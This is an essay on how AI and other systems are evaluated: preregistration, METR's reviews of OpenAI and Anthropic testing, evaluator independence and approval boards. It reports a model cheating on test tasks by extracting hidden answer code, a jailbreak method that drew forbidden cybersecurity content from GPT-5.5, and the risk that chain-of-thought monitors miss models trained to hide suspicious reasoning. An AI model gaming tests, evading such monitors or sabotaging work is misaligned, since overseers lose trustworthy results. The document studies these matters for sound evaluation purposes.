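Some arithmetic shows how odd the 96% is. Let t be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. With the customary 5% rate of false alarms, the share of positive results should be

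share = t × power + (1 − t) × 0.05

The Center for Open Science requires a power of at least 90% for registered reports that use significance tests. If every study had 90% power, psychologists would get positive results 90% of the time even if they tested only true hypotheses. To reach 96%, they would have to be right every time and run studies with 96% power. Psychology is notorious for low power, as Scheel pointed out in an earlier conference talk, *Positive result rates in psychology*. Many negative results must therefore be missing from the ordinary literature, or researchers must have turned them into positive ones by trying several analyses. At 90% power, a share of 44% would mean that a little under half of the hypotheses were true, which is plausible.

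Early review may not account for the whole 52-point gap, because researchers choose the format. Researchers who have a risky idea, or who want to repeat a famous experiment that they suspect will fail, have good reason to want a promise of publication before doing the work. Scheel also warned in the talk that the gap might be smaller for original studies alone. Researchers who volunteer for this much scrutiny may already be more careful than average.

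Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Preregistration in practice* describes two. In one, 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of ordinary ones had positive results, and in the other, 48% and 66% did. Both comparisons grouped registered reports with other preregistered studies, so we would expect a smaller difference if outside review matters. But the rate for ordinary papers also ranges from 66% to 96% across the three comparisons, so the results evidently depend a lot on which papers researchers sample and how they decide that a result is positive.

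Comparing papers within one journal removes some of these problems. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* began offering an early version of the format in the mid-1970s, and *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) compared its registered and unregistered papers over 17 years. Wiseman and colleagues concluded that the approach had helped reduce questionable research practices, though they call their evidence circumstantial.

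*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers used 19 criteria to compare the quality of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and found no difference in novelty.

For the hospital, this is decent evidence that people report different results when they have to commit to a method first. It is weaker evidence that good results make reviewers lenient, because much of the same pattern could appear if authors simply didn't submit disappointing studies.

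### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

The best-documented attempt at something similar for a large AI model concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Because anyone can download the weights and train them further, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could retrain the model to reach what the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's researchers tried to do this themselves, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

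OpenAI asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss but not to repeat them. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes between these two kinds of work. In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests a model with its own methods and draws its own conclusions. In a methodology review, outsiders assess how OpenAI tests a model and interprets the results. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major AI labs have the infrastructure and skills to run fine-tuning on this scale.

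That is a fair reason, but the two kinds of work support different conclusions. A methodology reviewer can say that a test would probably have found a danger if there had been one, but only someone who runs the model, or at least checks the raw results, can say what the test found.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, was one of the reviewers. After running a pilot on another of its models, o4-mini, OpenAI gave METR an early draft of its paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from the pilot. METR and the other reviewers met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions and then made their recommendations. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. The main review therefore took place between the pilot and these experiments, as it would in a registered report. METR later read the published paper to see what OpenAI had changed.

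OpenAI limited the recommendations to additional tests and better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Even serious flaws were out of scope if they would take longer to fix. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

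METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so it seemed that this test alone might decide whether a model counted as "High". METR asked for more checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI also had o3 insert errors into biology protocols to create training data that resembled the test more closely.

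OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows eight adopted and one more, from the six urgent ones, partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations about drawing out capabilities but only two of the six about additional tests. METR's scoring was also fairly generous. It had asked for plots showing how performance in biology and cybersecurity changes when the model gets more computation to answer, and it counted this as done although OpenAI supplied them for only one test.

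The recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as "High", which was also the recommendation most like a registered plan. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process that weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it did have "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. The thresholds may be good, but people outside the company can't be sure that they stayed the same once the results came in. METR suggests, as a practical compromise, that developers share updated thresholds with the public or with outside reviewers before running the tests that use them.

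The confidentiality terms caused a related problem. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It says it did not alter its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it did make one material edit. Its discussion of the thresholds had mentioned differences between OpenAI's early draft and the published paper, and OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because the company regards drafts as confidential. METR could therefore compare the plan with the final paper, which is the purpose of the second review in a registered report, but it could not publish what it found.

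OpenAI says that the reviewers pointed out gaps relevant to its decision and that the feedback process addressed them. METR's account supports this for most of the urgent items but not for the thresholds. The reviewers had no power to delay the release over the thresholds.

### One scoring rule, three answers

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, on a set of software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A single scoring rule mattered more than everything else in the test.

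The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard rule is to count such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the estimate under two other rules.

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
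| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. If the cheating attempts count as failures, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If they are left out, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 20 hours, but the estimate is based on only six attempts. When METR dropped cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its long tasks.

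None of the three rules is absurd, because a cheating attempt does not show whether the model could have done the work honestly. Anyone free to choose a rule after seeing the table could describe the model as a modest advance or an enormous one. METR did not have that freedom because it had its rule beforehand, but it still did not treat 11.3 hours as the true figure. It says that none of the figures is a robust measurement, and it relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

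Even when a rule is fixed in advance, someone still has to decide which attempts were cheating. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers disqualified some of its successes. A careful plan would define cheating and keep the people who judge the attempts from seeing the running estimate.

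The playbook lists other choices that a reviewer of a test plan should look for, including the harness (the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work) and the token budget (the limit on how much text the model can read and write, measured in small pieces called tokens). When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. A result obtained with a low budget is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI wants reports to describe it that way and to state which claim the test was meant to support.

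### How reliably can reviewers spot a bad plan?

All of this assumes that reviewers can recognise a flawed test from its description. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can do this. They took experiments from 981 prominent machine learning papers and had a language model write up each design, then write a second version with one planted flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The designs were typically about 1,050 words long, and the flaw changed about 2% of the text. The final set had 1,858 pairs.

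The models had to pick the sounder design in each pair, once with the original first and once with the flawed version first. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5, one of the two best performers, scored 77.9%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but got both orders right for only 43% of pairs, so its choice often depended on which design it read first.

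A hospital or review board usually gets one plan, without a sounder version to compare it with. When the models rated each design separately, Opus 5 gave the original the higher rating in 68.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Real plans can also have several flaws at once, and Ebadian and colleagues consider their results optimistic for that reason. However, they had removed pairs that were easy for some models, which lowers the scores.

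When the models answered wrongly, they had often noticed the planted change but excused it because the flawed design described it openly or because it was common practice. One flawed design left certain failures out of a win rate. A model called this a red flag when it saw the original design first, but praised it when it saw the flawed one first. This inconsistency is worrying because deciding what to do with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts is a similar problem.

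People with graduate training in machine learning checked 210 pairs of designs, each containing an original and a flawed version. Of these pairs, 128 came from the final set and the rest were generated from a broader pool of papers. The reviewers first chose a design without knowing which was the original, although the software highlighted the differences. They chose the original in 123 pairs (59%) and the flawed version in 73, and were undecided about 14. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this result as a measure of human skill, partly because the sample had disproportionately many hard cases.

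The reviewers then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and serious. They accepted it in 166 pairs, or an estimated 86% of the whole set after weighting for the hard cases. In most of the remaining pairs, they agreed that the method had changed but did not think it had clearly got worse. Some called the change a legitimate alternative. Only one reviewer judged each pair, and reading an explanation of the flaw first may have made them more likely to accept it. Of the 73 who had preferred the flawed design, 46 accepted that the flaw was valid after reading the explanation.

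So more than one reviewer, human or machine, should have to approve a plan. It also helps to tell reviewers what to look for. On a harder set of pairs of designs, the two models tested did better when the prompt said that one design contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. A hospital could give its reviewers a list of questions, such as whether both methods get the same information and whether the score measures what the claim is about.

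### Testing that nobody can script

Testers who probe a system for unexpected behavior have a serious objection to reviewing the test plan in advance. They use each result to decide what to try next, and the most valuable findings are often problems nobody thought to look for. No plan for the sepsis model would have mentioned constant false alarms on the surgical ward.

Registered reports have faced this objection from the start. The Center for Open Science replies that researchers may explore as much as they like, provided that they report it under a separate heading. They can also register a decision tree for choosing an analysis based on what the data look like. METR could adopt such a rule for the next model that cheats, and publish all three estimates without headlining any of them if the rate of cheating is above a certain level. Researchers who need one experiment's result to design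 the next can register the experiments one at a time.

How much the label matters depends on what the testers claim. Experts at the AI Security Institute, probing GPT-5.5, found a single method that got the model to produce forbidden cybersecurity content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. This shows that the safeguards can fail, whether or not the experts had registered a plan. But if they had found nothing, a reader would want to know what they had planned to try and how long they had tried. The plan also matters for any claim about how often something happens. The hospital's testers can report the surgical ward's false alarms straight away as an exploratory finding, then count them properly in the next few months of patients.

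Plans also change for good reasons, and a log lets readers judge those reasons. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and tested models again under the new setup. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software keep the log. Many researchers now work through AI agents, so their conversations with the agents already contain their decisions and failed attempts. A background program could extract these and note whether a person or the AI had proposed each step. The paper argues that registered reports foundered because the paperwork was extra work that went unrewarded. "Foundered" seems too harsh for a format that hundreds of journals offer, though nine weeks of review would be a burden on any AI company with a release date. An automatic log would take testers much less time, but the hospital would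 still want a copy that the vendor cannot edit.

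## What makes an evaluator independent

A log that the vendor cannot edit doesn't help much if the vendor picks and pays the people who write in it. Suppose the vendor of the sepsis model offers to pay a respected laboratory to test it. The laboratory had no part in building the model, so the vendor calls it independent. But the vendor can tell the laboratory which wards to leave out, read the report before the hospital does, and hire a different laboratory next year.

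### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who check critical software treat these as separate problems. IEEE (2005), a professional body that publishes engineering standards, defined three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012, its standard for checking software. (IEEE (2025) has since brought out a newer edition.)

Evaluators have technical independence if they took no part in developing the system, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools. They may share a tool that would cost too much to duplicate, such as a large simulator, but they must first check it for errors that could hide errors in the system. They have managerial independence if they belong to a separate organisation that decides what to test, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. They have financial independence if someone outside the development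 organisation controls their budget, so that nobody can divert the money when the project runs late.

Any one of the three can be missing while the other two hold. Suppose the hospital's own statisticians test the sepsis model, on the hospital's budget, and report to its board. To save time, they use the vendor's evaluation code, which counts scores from after the doctors have ordered antibiotics. Even though they work honestly, they will get the same figure as the vendor's brochure. If the vendor's tests and the statisticians' tests each miss one flaw in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one flaw in a hundred will get past both. But if the misses come from code they share, both can miss the same one in ten.

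In some large engineering projects, a lead contractor builds part of the system and also hires the firm that checks it. According to IEEE, the checkers are technically and financially independent, because they have their own staff and a separate budget, but they lack managerial independence because they report to a company whose work they are checking. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a study of the Space Shuttle's software, is more sceptical of this arrangement because the checkers' money also comes from the lead contractor. That scepticism seems right, since a separate budget offers little protection if the lead contractor sets next year's amount.

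The same study includes an example of an evaluator without financial independence. In the early 1990s, a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center helped check the Shuttle's software, which contractors such as IBM had written. The office reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme paid for part of this work.

In IEEE's weakest arrangement, called "embedded", people from the developer's own organisation work alongside the development team with minimal independence of any kind. In 2026, AI companies began using the same word for outside evaluators who work inside a company, so an "embedded evaluator" may be far more independent than the IEEE term suggests.

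### When one AI agent checks another

An AI agent can now write a program, write the tests for it, and report that the program passed. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, adapt the three kinds of independence to this case. For technical independence, the agent that verifies the program must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may be a different model. For managerial independence, the software that runs the builder must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. Financial independence becomes "incentive independence", meaning the verifier's objective must not depend on the builder's success, since a verifier rewarded whenever the program passes has the same incentive as the builder.

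Sion and April tested only technical independence. They used three small programs (one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, one for equipment loans) and 46 planted faults. A builder agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote its own version of each program and tests for it. Verifiers then wrote further tests without seeing the builder's. The researchers measured how many planted faults each set of tests caught, averaged over five runs.

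| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh start, specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh start, specification and code | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh start, specification first and code afterwards | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and code afterwards | 85.1% |

The main preregistered comparison was between the builder and the same-model verifier that saw the specification first. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder on one, and they tied on 34. If each of the 12 untied faults were a coin toss, a split this lopsided would happen only about 0.6% of the time.

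All the builder's programs were correct, so it had understood its task, but it had not tested some of the subtle requirements they met. For example, the code that stops a retried payment from going through twice has to belong to the user, not the login session. A later change could break this without failing any of the builder's tests.

Using a model from another company as the verifier brought no benefit, which is surprising if shared training is expected to give models the same blind spots. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have done less work, since it used little more than half as many tokens as the best verifier. The comparison also doesn't show how a verifier behaves when the builder controls or rewards it.

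### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence about control and reward comes from human auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required some of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, samples its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

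The scheme had strong formal safeguards. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, and plants reported paying an average of about 24,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The new rules had four parts:

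- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

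Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants that had hired their own auditors. The auditors had not known that the colleges might do this. They had reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit for airborne particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% were.

The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

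| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| In the auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In the back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Clustering of this kind doesn't prove dishonesty by itself, because a plant trying to meet the limit as cheaply as possible could also end up just under it. Only the back-checks ruled out that explanation.

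Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants reported about 29% of readings as legal when they were not, compared with about 5% for assigned auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

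The plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

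Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Honest auditors would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would leave auditors free to take money from plants on the side, and back-checks alone would leave them with a reason to be known as lenient. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, since the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. But this evidence is weaker than the main results, because everyone in the reformed group started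 accuracy pay at the same time.

### What carries over to machine learning

An AI evaluator chosen by the company it evaluates has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. An auditor's contract didn't have to specify the result, because everyone knew that the plant could hire a different auditor the next year.

An auditor who accepts 24,000 rupees for work worth 40,000 will probably skip some of it. An honest AI evaluator faces a similar problem when it gets too little time, as SecureBio did with Astra.

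Random assignment is harder to copy because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. Qualified AI evaluators are few and overlap heavily with AI companies' staff and contractors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Choosing at random among three organisations would do little to ensure independence if two of them employed the company's former researchers.

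Back-checks are even harder. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same outlet with the same equipment for a modest fee. The hospital can check the sepsis model in a similar way by running it again on stored records, where it already knows who developed sepsis. But re-measuring a very rare failure would take a huge number of new trials. And if an evaluator concludes that a language model could not help anyone build a weapon, there may never be a known correct answer to check that conclusion against.

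Two honest AI evaluators can also disagree because they use different methods, such as different rules for counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. If evaluators' pay depended on agreement with a second team, they would learn to copy that team's method, even if their own was better.

A second team can still re-check parts of an AI evaluation with little work. It could repeat a random fifth of the test runs, score the same transcripts without seeing the first team's scores, and confirm that the report includes the failures recorded in the log. These checks would catch invented or careless results, but not a badly chosen test.

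Planted flaws offer another substitute. Duflo and colleagues mention the economist Rahman's theoretical proposal that whoever hires an inspector secretly change something at random and see whether the inspector reports it. This would be a bad idea with toxic waste, but it is easy with software. The hospital could give its testers several versions of a model without telling them that one relies on the antibiotic order. *Key Institutional Considerations* similarly suggests, based on forensic laboratories, mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which ones are simulated. These tests would show whether evaluators find and report known kinds of flaws, but would show less about whether they can find kinds that nobody has thought of.

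### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators inside their firms. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the leakage survey. The letter sets out five conditions.

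| Condition | What the signatories want |
|---|---|
| Independence | No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it, or makes its pay depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses conflicts of interest. |
| Differing viewpoints | Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them make their disagreements known. |
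| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to redact, and only for reasons such as trade secrets, privacy and security. |
| Protection from retaliation | Evaluators have reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on even after unflattering findings. |
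| Access | Evaluators can see what senior employees who do comparable work can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties, and can talk to staff one to one. |

The first condition mostly concerns financial independence. The second helps with technical independence, because people from different backgrounds are less likely to overlook the same thing. The third and much of the fourth would protect managerial independence, since an evaluator that needs permission to publish, or fears a lawsuit, does not fully control its own findings. The fifth concerns access, which is separate from independence.

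These conditions are weaker than the Gujarat reforms in an important way, because a company could meet them and still choose and pay its evaluators. The demand for secure funding is meant to reduce this danger, but the signatories don't specify who should provide the money. The second condition could work like a back-check if two organisations examined the same risk separately. But if a company invites one organisation for biology and another for cybersecurity, nobody checks the work of either.

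Some signatories lead organisations that could do the evaluations, such as Transluce and FAR.AI, so they have an interest in companies accepting evaluators on good terms. That does not make the conditions wrong, and most of these conditions would also make it harder for a company to hire a compliant evaluator.

The signatories want conditions like these to become enforceable standards. They cite AEF-1, a voluntary standard that defines terms for independent evaluations, and note its early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. Adoption by evaluators alone has a limited effect, because a company that dislikes the terms can look for an evaluator who has not adopted them.

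### Who should pay

Several writers want to end companies' control over how their assessors are paid. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which they estimated would be $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate those who work with a single company. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it audited Enron's books.

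The case for rotating auditors looks weak given the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports. Auditors who move on still have a reason to be lenient if their next client also wants leniency. Rotation may do more good when the fund, rather than the client, chooses the auditor.

Companies can also stop paying into a voluntary fund. *Key Institutional Considerations* points to the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for the board with $130 million, but the board still relies on Meta for further money. The paper therefore argues for a mandatory fund. US law already makes listed companies pay for the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. A separate administrator would collect the money and assign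 an evaluator to each company, and neither companies nor evaluators would help govern it. The proposal also reserves some money for repeat evaluations, which neither side could veto. These resemble the Gujarat back-checks more closely than anything in the letter does.

Even this would leave some conflicts in place. An evaluator may own shares in the company or hope for a job there. *Key Institutional Considerations* would bar people from evaluating a company in which they or their close family hold shares, and would stop evaluators from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find. Hopes of a job would be harder to address. The fund's administrator would also become very powerful, and might come to prefer evaluators who cause little trouble.

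From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to undergo a yearly audit by "financially independent" auditors. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, the statute names no authority to decide which auditors qualify, so much will depend on how people interpret "financially independent."

Independent funding also does not help if the auditor has to answer the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor with a secure income and no ties to the employer would have had the same narrow task.

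### Does distance cost too much knowledge?

The main objection to independent evaluators is that they know less about the system than the people who built it. They need time to learn how it works, and by the time they report a problem the developers may have moved on. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. This was an impression rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. An outsider who tests a language model with the wrong settings may also conclude that it can't do something its developers use it for every day.

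Independence depends on who chooses the evaluators, pays them and controls what they report. It is separate from access, which is what evaluators can see and whom they can ask. A developer's own testers usually have plenty of access but little independence. An outside professor who has seen only the developer's promotional material is independent but has little access.

The audit reform in Gujarat supports this reply. It changed who chose and paid the auditors and who checked their work. Assigned auditors made the same kind of visit to the same kind of plant as hired ones and measured the same pollutants, but their reports were much more accurate, and they lost no access.

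Sion and April's results also suggest that an evaluator can benefit from both distance from the builder and access to the code, if the distance comes first. Their best verifier wrote its first tests from the specification alone. The researchers froze those tests before showing it the code, so that the builder's thinking could not influence them, and then let it add more. A verifier that never saw the code caught fewer faults, and 1.9% of its tests wrongly rejected correct behaviour, against 0.7% for the one that saw the code later. These differences are small and come from exploratory comparisons.

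The independent verifiers also needed a way for the builder to dispute their results. At first, the best verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. The main cause was a defect in the researchers' testing software, which could not run some of the tests and counted them as failures. The defect was discovered because a builder agent objected. Hospital testers who refuse all contact with the vendor to protect their independence could make a similar mistake and never find out.

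In practice, though, the two variables tend to be correlated. Unless a law or contract requires access, a company grants it only to people it trusts, and evaluators who want to return have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. People who share an office also come to share assumptions, which is why IEEE accepts some loss of technical independence when outside checkers work side by side with developers. *Key Institutional Considerations* quotes researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between AI evaluators and company staff. Gujarat's reforms could not have solved this problem, because its auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, whereas an evaluator may work inside an AI company for months.

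The hospital has more control over this than most buyers because it has not yet paid. It can make access to the vendor's documents and engineers a condition of the purchase, and choose and pay the testers itself. The testers can write their plan and run a first round of tests before they meet the engineers, then ask them as many questions as they like.

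## Whether a separate board should approve each stage

Suppose the hospital does all of this, and its testers submit a report recommending that it buy the retrained sepsis model. The hospital's director could sign the contract immediately. Or she could first send the report to a board of three people who took no part in the tests, such as a statistician, an intensive-care nurse and a doctor from another hospital, and agree not to sign unless the board approves.

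The argument for having a separate board approve each stage has four premises: evaluators grow attached to their own findings, a second reader catches errors they miss, a reader who can refuse approval gets more attention than one who can only comment, and refusing a system early costs less than refusing it late. These premises don't depend on who hires or pays the evaluators, so the argument applies even to fully independent ones.

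People can get attached to their own work and miss errors in it, which is a reason to have a second reader. Whether that reader also needs a veto depends on how often people ignore good advice. The case for a veto at every stage rests on how much an early refusal would save.

### Certifiers, laboratories and generals

Product certification already separates evaluation from approval. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, requires at least one person who took no part in the evaluation to review its results. A person or committee that also took no part in the evaluation then decides whether to grant the certificate. The same person may both review the results and make the decision. The certifier can hire an outside laboratory to do the testing, but it must make the decision itself and give the client reasons for a refusal.

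This requirement is modest. A colleague from the same office who hadn't worked on the evaluation would satisfy it, and would have to decide only once, at the end.

Common Criteria, a scheme that many governments use to certify the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, assigns evaluation and approval to different organisations. The vendor writes a "security target", which sets out what the product should protect and against which threats. A licensed laboratory, usually paid by the vendor, checks that document and then examines the product against it. A certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, supervises the laboratory, reviews its reports and decides whether to issue the certificate. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, the laboratory therefore has to satisfy a certifier as well as its customer.

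Two organisations can still miss the same flaw. In 2017, researchers showed that a popular family of smart-card chips with Common Criteria certificates generated encryption keys so weak that an attacker with enough computing power could work out the secret key from the public one. Estonia, which used the chips in its national identity cards, had to block the digital functions of hundreds of thousands of cards until their holders updated them.

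The American military comes closer to approval at each stage. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

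The armed services test their own weapons, separately from the officials who approve them, and another Pentagon office judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards. That office also approves the operational test plans for major programmes before anyone sees results. If a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings later change beyond what the officials approved, it needs a new approval before development and another before fielding.

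The exemptions are wide. Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must be tested, but only some need the senior officials' approval, as War on the Rocks explains. The directive exempts, among others, operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming attacks. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive doesn't cover early research and experiments either. According to the same article, the deputy secretary may waive either or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

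An earlier version of the directive dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group critical of the policy, reports that a department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or perhaps the exemptions covered every weapon proposed. Either way, those years provide no evidence about whether the officials would have caught a problem.

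The rules described here are from the 2023 version of the directive. The panels and exemptions may change, because in June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026).

### The board can grow attached too

The premise that testers become attached to their conclusions rests on general psychology rather than on studies of people who evaluate machine learning systems. People tend to give more weight to evidence that fits what they already believe. A tester who has spent six weeks on a report in favour of buying the model will probably interpret a late, unfavourable result in the model's favour. Testers can also become attached to a fault they have reported. If they have told the whole hospital about false alarms on the surgical ward, they won't want to find that they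 misread the time stamps.

Once the members of a separate board have approved the design, they too have a stake in it being good. If the pilot reveals a basic flaw two stages later, they have to admit that they missed it. A board that approves every stage could therefore become a little more lenient each time, which would undermine the reason for having a separate board.

Changing some of the members between gates would help. The Pentagon's panels already change one official out of three, though probably because a different under secretary is responsible for each phase. For the last decision, the hospital could bring in one new member who had not approved any earlier stage. This would make the argument from attachment workable, but that argument supports using fresh readers more than it supports a standing board.

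### What a second reader found at Anthropic

There is better evidence that second readers catch errors. In 2025, Anthropic reported on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions, such as planting flaws in safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. It asked METR to comment publicly on the argument, which METR did in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

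METR ran no new tests for the review. It read an internal review by another Anthropic team and the full report, including passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. It then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions the argument depended on and asked the company to confirm each one.

One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. People and programs monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to omit them without changing its behaviour, and the monitors will miss the problem. Anthropic first said that training had involved a negligible amount of such pressure. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

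METR asked a question, and the people who had made the claim found the error themselves. METR could not have found it by reading, because the evidence was inside the company. With little effort, a hospital board could similarly ask the testers how they know that nobody at the vendor has seen last year's patient records.

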